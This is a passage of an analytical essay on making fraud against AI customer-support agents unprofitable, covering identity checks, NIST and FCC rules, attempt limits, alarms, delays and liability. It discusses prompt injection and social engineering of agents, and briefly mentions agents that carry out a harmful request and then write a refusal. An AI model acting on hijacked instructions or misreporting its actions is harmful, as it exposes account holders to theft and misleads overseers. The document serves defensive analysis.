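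OpenAI compares the agent to a support employee who can give out refunds and gift cards. The employer expects customers to mislead this person sometimes, so software caps what any one customer can receive. OpenAI advises companies to build the same controls for an agent that a human in its position should have. A cap also means that a thief needs a new identity each time they reach the limit. If the limit is $100 and a new identity costs $50, the thief spends at least half the proceeds on identities.

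OpenAI had made a similar comparison in December 2025, writing that prompt injection, like scams, was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025). The Decoder called the comparison misleading, and prompt injection does lack a close human counterpart. Even so, a refund cap limits the loss whether the customer lied to the model or hijacked it.

Account recovery needs another kind of check, and NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) set strict rules for it. If the owner never proved an identity when opening the account, the guidelines allow only a recovery code, either saved in advance or sent to an address or contact on file. An account with 2FA requires two codes obtained by different methods, one code plus a login method the owner still has, or a repeat of the original identity check. NIST does not list a conversation with an agent as a way to meet either requirement. Under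 these rules, the new email addresses that the Instagram thieves supplied would have been useless. But NIST writes the guidelines for government services, and companies can ignore them.

The US telecoms regulator's order to mobile carriers, *Protecting Consumers from SIM-Swap and Port-Out Fraud* (FCC, 2023), does not count biographical details, account details, recent payments or call records as secure proof of identity for a SIM change. That covers the answers behind 30 of the 39 successful swaps in the Princeton experiment, but not the nine in which the caller gave no correct answer. For those cases, the order requires carriers to train their staff and to keep them from seeing a customer's information until the caller has passed the check, so that they can't give away a billing address, for example, as a hint.

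The FCC chose not to list approved methods, partly because a list could help thieves plan attacks and discourage carriers from improving on it. It also declined to make carriers follow NIST's guidelines. Instead, it requires carriers to review their methods at least once a year.

The rules have been slow to take effect. The FCC adopted them in November 2023 but indefinitely delayed the parts that involve collecting information, which the White House budget office had to review. Trade associations then asked the FCC to postpone every deadline until March 2025 or the end of that review, and it granted part of the request, according to American Legal Blogger (2024). The order is therefore a better guide to what the FCC considers secure than to what every carrier does.

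The best evidence that tighter checks work comes from T-Mobile, which had granted all ten of the Princeton callers' requests. *T-Mobile says it's winning the fight against SIM swap attacks* (Keverenge, 2026) reports the company's claim that successful swaps have fallen by more than 99% since 2022. T-Mobile credits tighter identity checks, biometric verification and features such as SIM Protection. The figure is the company's own and combines the effects of several changes. p may also have fallen by less than 99%. If p fell by 90%, and thieves responded by making 90% fewer attempts, successful swaps would fall by 99%.

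Thieves can also move to a different target. T-Mobile's staff now log in with hardware security keys, and the company says phishing compromises over 99% fewer of their logins. But TeleSemana's *T-Mobile revela cómo contuvo a Salt Typhoon* (2026) reports that attacks using login details fell by 35% in a recent year while attempted intrusions rose by 37%. T-Mobile interprets this as attackers changing tactics. A company that fixes its support agent should expect some of the same thieves to target its human support desk or its customers' mailboxes instead.

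Fixed checks are hardest on customers who have lost everything the software accepts. The wireless industry asked the FCC to consider an exception for travellers who had forgotten a PIN or did not have it with them. The FCC refused, since a thief can also claim to be travelling, and suggested other methods such as email. To prevent such lockouts, NIST encourages people to set up at least two ways to log in, and requires companies that send recovery codes to let customers register at least two addresses. Customers who still have access can set these up in a few minutes, but the measures do not help those who lose access before doing so.

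### Training the model

Developers can also lower p by training models on attacks. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Hardens ChatGPT Atlas Against Prompt Injection Attacks* describes a language model that OpenAI trained to attack its browser agent. When this model finds a new class of successful attack, OpenAI trains an updated agent to resist it. This can fix a weakness before criminals find it, and shorten the reuse window if they already have.

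Attempts in the late-2025 competition worked about 17 times as often on the weakest model as on the most resistant, which suggests that training helps a great deal. But a thief can get around training by finding or buying a new method, and training can't give a model a way to verify that the person typing has really lost a phone. OpenAI expects a "maximally intelligent" model to resist social engineering better than a human agent, but accepts that such a model may not be feasible or cost-effective for every job.

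A more suspicious model also refuses more honest people. The safety rules that protected GPT-5.4 in the simulated family scams also raised its refusals of genuine requests by ten percentage points. Those agents were personal assistants, and the rules were instructions, which are less precise than training. Still, a similar rise at a support desk would mean about 100,000 more refusals for every million honest requests.

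### Making new identities expensive

A company can raise r by offering an agent's riskier tools only to customers who have logged in, proved their identity or held an account for some time. For example, a shop might allow refunds by chat only on accounts that are at least six months old and have a completed purchase. A thief would then have to prepare accounts six months ahead, and would lose that work each time the shop blocked one.

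The higher price of text-message verification in Japan and Australia suggests that identity rules can raise prices. But where verification costs only about ten cents, requiring a phone number barely affects a thief who wants a thousand accounts, and it excludes honest people who have no phone.

Thieves can get around account-age requirements by stealing or buying old accounts, and a stolen account comes with its purchase history. They can also fake some proofs of identity. At Instagram, thieves reportedly used AI to get past a selfie check.

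CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to tell people from programs, are a weaker way to make automation expensive, because services sell solutions in bulk. Suppose a service charges $2 per thousand solutions. One puzzle per attempt would then add ten cents to a beginner's cost per success and less than half a cent for a thief with a working method. To raise the beginner's cost from $4 to the $80 it would be against a human desk, the company would have to require about 760 puzzles per attempt.

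The puzzle also costs honest customers more than it costs the thief. If it takes ten seconds and their time is worth $15 an hour, each solution costs them about four cents, twenty times what the thief pays. Over a million requests, customers would spend nearly 2,800 hours on puzzles. If the market price of solutions fell, the thief would pay even less, but customers would save no time. A CAPTCHA may still be worth using against crude programs that make millions of requests, but not as the main defence of a tool that can give away an account.

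Identity requirements are hardest to apply to people who are locked out, because they can't log in to show that their account is old. A company can repeat the identity check it made when the account was opened, as NIST suggests, but many services never made one. Checking identity documents only at recovery has limited value, because even a genuine document can't be matched to an account under a nickname.

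### Limits on failed attempts

Limits on failed guesses need to count them both by requester and by target account. Suppose a company emails a six-digit recovery code that is valid for 24 hours, the longest NIST allows for email. If each requester gets five guesses and a new identity costs ten cents, a thief could try all million codes for $20,000, and would spend about half that on average. That would be worth paying if the account holds millions in cryptocurrency. A limit of five guesses per account would cut the thief's chance to 1 in 200,000 for each code, however many identities the thief bought.

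A limit on guesses per account protects against a thief who wants a particular account, but not against one who will take any account. Five guesses at each of 200,000 accounts would open one on average. If the company also limits each requester to five guesses, the thief needs 200,000 identities, which again costs $20,000, for a random account that may be worthless.

When the FCC required carriers to adopt procedures for failed authentication attempts, it cited the Princeton callers, who had given wrong answers without consequence. It let carriers design the procedures after T-Mobile argued that customers often fail repeatedly because they lose or forget their login details. It also declined to require carriers to warn the customer after several failures. Carriers had objected that they typically don't know why someone is trying to prove their identity until that person has succeeded. This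 objection is weaker for an AI support agent, since most customers explain what they want in their first message.

A per-account limit on failed attempts lets a stranger lock out the owner by failing on purpose. Companies can reduce this harm by blocking only the method under attack. If someone uses up the guesses for an emailed code, the owner should still be able to use a saved code or log in normally.

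### Alarms on similar conversations

Monitoring for patterns across conversations can catch an attacker who never fails twice on the same account. Such patterns include the same story told about hundreds of accounts and a sudden increase in requests to add a new email address.

The evidence for such alarms is indirect. The person behind the fake-simulation attack in the late-2025 competition kept reusing it with only small changes, so even a skilled attacker may repeat recognisable text. Attackers could avoid this by having a language model rewrite the story each time. The action is harder to disguise, because a thief who wants an account still has to get the agent to change the account's email address or password. Alarms based on tool calls should therefore stay effective for longer than alarms based on wording. They would also catch agents that carry out a harmful request and then write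 a refusal.

Honest requests vastly outnumber fraudulent ones, so even an accurate alarm mostly flags honest people. Suppose a company receives a million recovery requests, 1,000 of them fraudulent, and its alarm catches 900 of those. Staff then check everyone the alarm flags, at $13.50 each, Gartner's median cost for a contact with staff. All the rates in this example are assumptions.

| False-alarm rate | Honest customers flagged | Honest customers flagged per thief caught | Cost of the checks |
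|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,950 | 56 | $686,000 |
| 1% | 9,990 | 11 | $147,000 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 1 | $26,000 |

If each theft would cost its victim $200, catching 900 thieves saves $180,000. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the checks alone cost nearly four times that. At 1%, the savings exceed the cost of the checks by $33,000, or $3.30 for each honest customer delayed, which is less than most people would pay to avoid losing access to their account for a day. At 0.1%, the net savings are about $155 per delayed customer, so the alarm is clearly worthwhile.

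This calculation overstates the alarm's benefit by assuming that staff always decide correctly. If one in twenty of the honest people flagged at the 1% rate also fail to satisfy the employee, about 500 people permanently lose their accounts, compared with 900 thefts prevented. The calculation also leaves out the benefit of deterrence, since some thieves will stop trying if nine in ten get caught.

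False alarms also affect some customers more than others. Someone who has just moved abroad, lost a phone and changed email provider looks much more like a thief than someone who has only forgotten a password does. An average false alarm rate of 1% could easily mean 0.2% for most customers and 20% for the few who most need help.

### Delays, notices and reversible changes

A company can let some fraudulent requests succeed and still make them unprofitable. If it notifies the owner through an old address and waits before completing the change, the owner has time to object. Suppose a stolen account is worth $200 and owners stop four thefts in five during the delay. Fooling the agent then earns the thief $40 on average. That is still a good return on the $4 it costs a beginner to fool the example AI agent, or the $1.11 it costs a thief with a working method. Adding the cost of $50 identities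 makes both thieves lose money.

NIST requires companies to notify customers of an account recovery at every email address and phone number on file for notices. Companies must let each customer register at least two. If the only one on file is where the recovery code went, the company must also send a letter. These rules guard against a thief who has taken over one email account and deletes the notices sent there.

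The FCC requires carriers to notify customers before a SIM change, because a text message sent afterwards would go to the thief. AT&T objected that customers would get so many notices they would start to ignore them. The FCC replied that people don't change SIM cards often enough for that. It sided with the Princeton researchers, who thought the only drawback was an occasional message that an honest customer can discard.

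But the FCC refused to require a 24-hour delay. The wireless industry's trade group, CTIA, had argued that a customer with a broken phone would go a full day without a reliable one, even for emergency calls. Carriers may still impose a delay when they consider it necessary to prevent fraud. Without a delay, the notice helps only people who see it within minutes, and customers are least likely to do that when they are asleep, on a plane or using a phone that has just stopped working.

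The argument about emergency calls doesn't apply to a shopping or social media account, where a day's wait is usually just annoying. NIST accepts that account recovery may involve long waits, since people seldom need it. A company can also let the customer in immediately and delay only the actions that make a thief money, such as changing where payments go or buying gift cards.

The FCC requires carriers to offer every customer a free lock that blocks SIM changes until the customer removes it. The FCC considers locks powerful, especially for likely targets, and required them to be free because poorer customers may suffer most from a theft. Locks burden only those who choose them, but people who have never heard of SIM swaps won't turn one on. The carrier also has to protect the removal process, or a thief will ask the support desk to remove the lock.

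Reversibility works best when the thief has to sell what was stolen. If Instagram let the old email address undo any recovery for thirty days, a buyer would pay much less for a stolen username. But if an honest user's old address belonged to a former employer or an ex-partner, they could use it to take over the account. Reversibility also wouldn't help once a thief had copied private messages or customer records.

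### Switching off one tool

Monitoring and a quick shutdown limit the number of victims over which an attacker can spread the cost of finding a method. If a method cost $2,000 to find, stopping the attacker after ten accounts instead of a thousand raises that cost from $2 to $200 per account.

Meta noticed the Instagram thefts after 44 days, when 20,225 accounts had been stolen, an average of 460 a day. At that rate, detection within a week would have limited the loss to about 3,200 accounts. The true number would probably have been lower, since the thefts seem to have been concentrated at the end.

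A company could check for flaws without waiting for victims to complain. Every hour, a program could ask the agent to send a dummy account's reset link to an unfamiliar address, and raise an alarm if the link arrived. At five cents a conversation, this would cost $1.20 a day. Such a test would probably have exposed Instagram's flaw within hours of the launch. It only covers mistakes that somebody thought to test for, so a thief with a more complicated method could go unnoticed.

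The switch should be as narrow as possible. If the company can turn off email changes alone, the agent can still answer questions and track parcels, and a fraud team will hesitate less before acting on a weak suspicion. A fast thief may still finish before anyone reacts. At a hundred accounts an hour, even a company that responded in three hours would lose 300 accounts.

Shutting down the AI agent hurts locked-out customers most, because they need it to get back into their accounts. The company therefore needs a fallback, and the obvious one is a human desk with strict rules. After the Instagram thefts, victims reportedly had no way to reach an employee. Keeping a human desk staffed for emergencies uses up some of the money the AI agent was supposed to save.

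### Who bears the loss

Suppose a control costs k and prevents losses of L, and the company bears a share b of those losses. A company that considers only its own costs will buy the control if

b·L > k

In the alarm example, L is $180,000. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, k is $147,000, so the company would have to bear at least 82% of the losses for the alarm to pay for itself. With the more accurate alarm, 14% would be enough. If account holders bear all the losses, the company will buy neither alarm.

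The company keeps the savings from automation, while its customers bear the losses from theft. At ContactBabel's prices, moving a million calls from human staff to a voice AI saves up to $6.76 million. If 1,000 thefts cost customers $200 each, they lose $200,000 in total. The company could compensate every victim in full and keep 97% of the maximum saving. Replacing staff can therefore be worthwhile even after counting the thefts, but the company has little reason to prevent more of them unless someone makes it pay for them.

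Courts and regulators sometimes make companies pay. Keverenge reports that T-Mobile paid $33 million after a SIM swap cost one customer $38 million in cryptocurrency. That payment would cover the checks in the 1% alarm example more than 200 times. Most victims lose far less and can't afford to sue. The privacy group EPIC has asked the FCC to close loopholes that let carriers evade liability in court, and to make carriers report fraud. If courts accepted Meta's argument that its terms of service promised no protection from hackers, it would be harder to make companies pay.

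Reputation gives companies another reason to pay for controls. T-Mobile published its figures after years of bad headlines about its security, presumably to win back customers' trust. But reputation works only if customers hear about thefts and can leave. Mobile customers can switch carriers and keep their numbers, whereas an Instagram user who leaves loses every follower. Without reporting rules like those EPIC wants, customers also can't compare companies' records.

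Making companies liable only for thefts could make them too strict. A company that pays for every stolen account, but nothing when it locks out an honest owner, will prefer to refuse anyone who looks doubtful. Mobile carriers have a further reason to refuse, because they keep customers who can't move their numbers to a rival. The FCC addresses this concern in its order by warning carriers not to use delays against legitimate requests. A rule that made companies pay for thefts would work better if they also had to give locked-out customers a decision by a deadline and let them appeal to a person.
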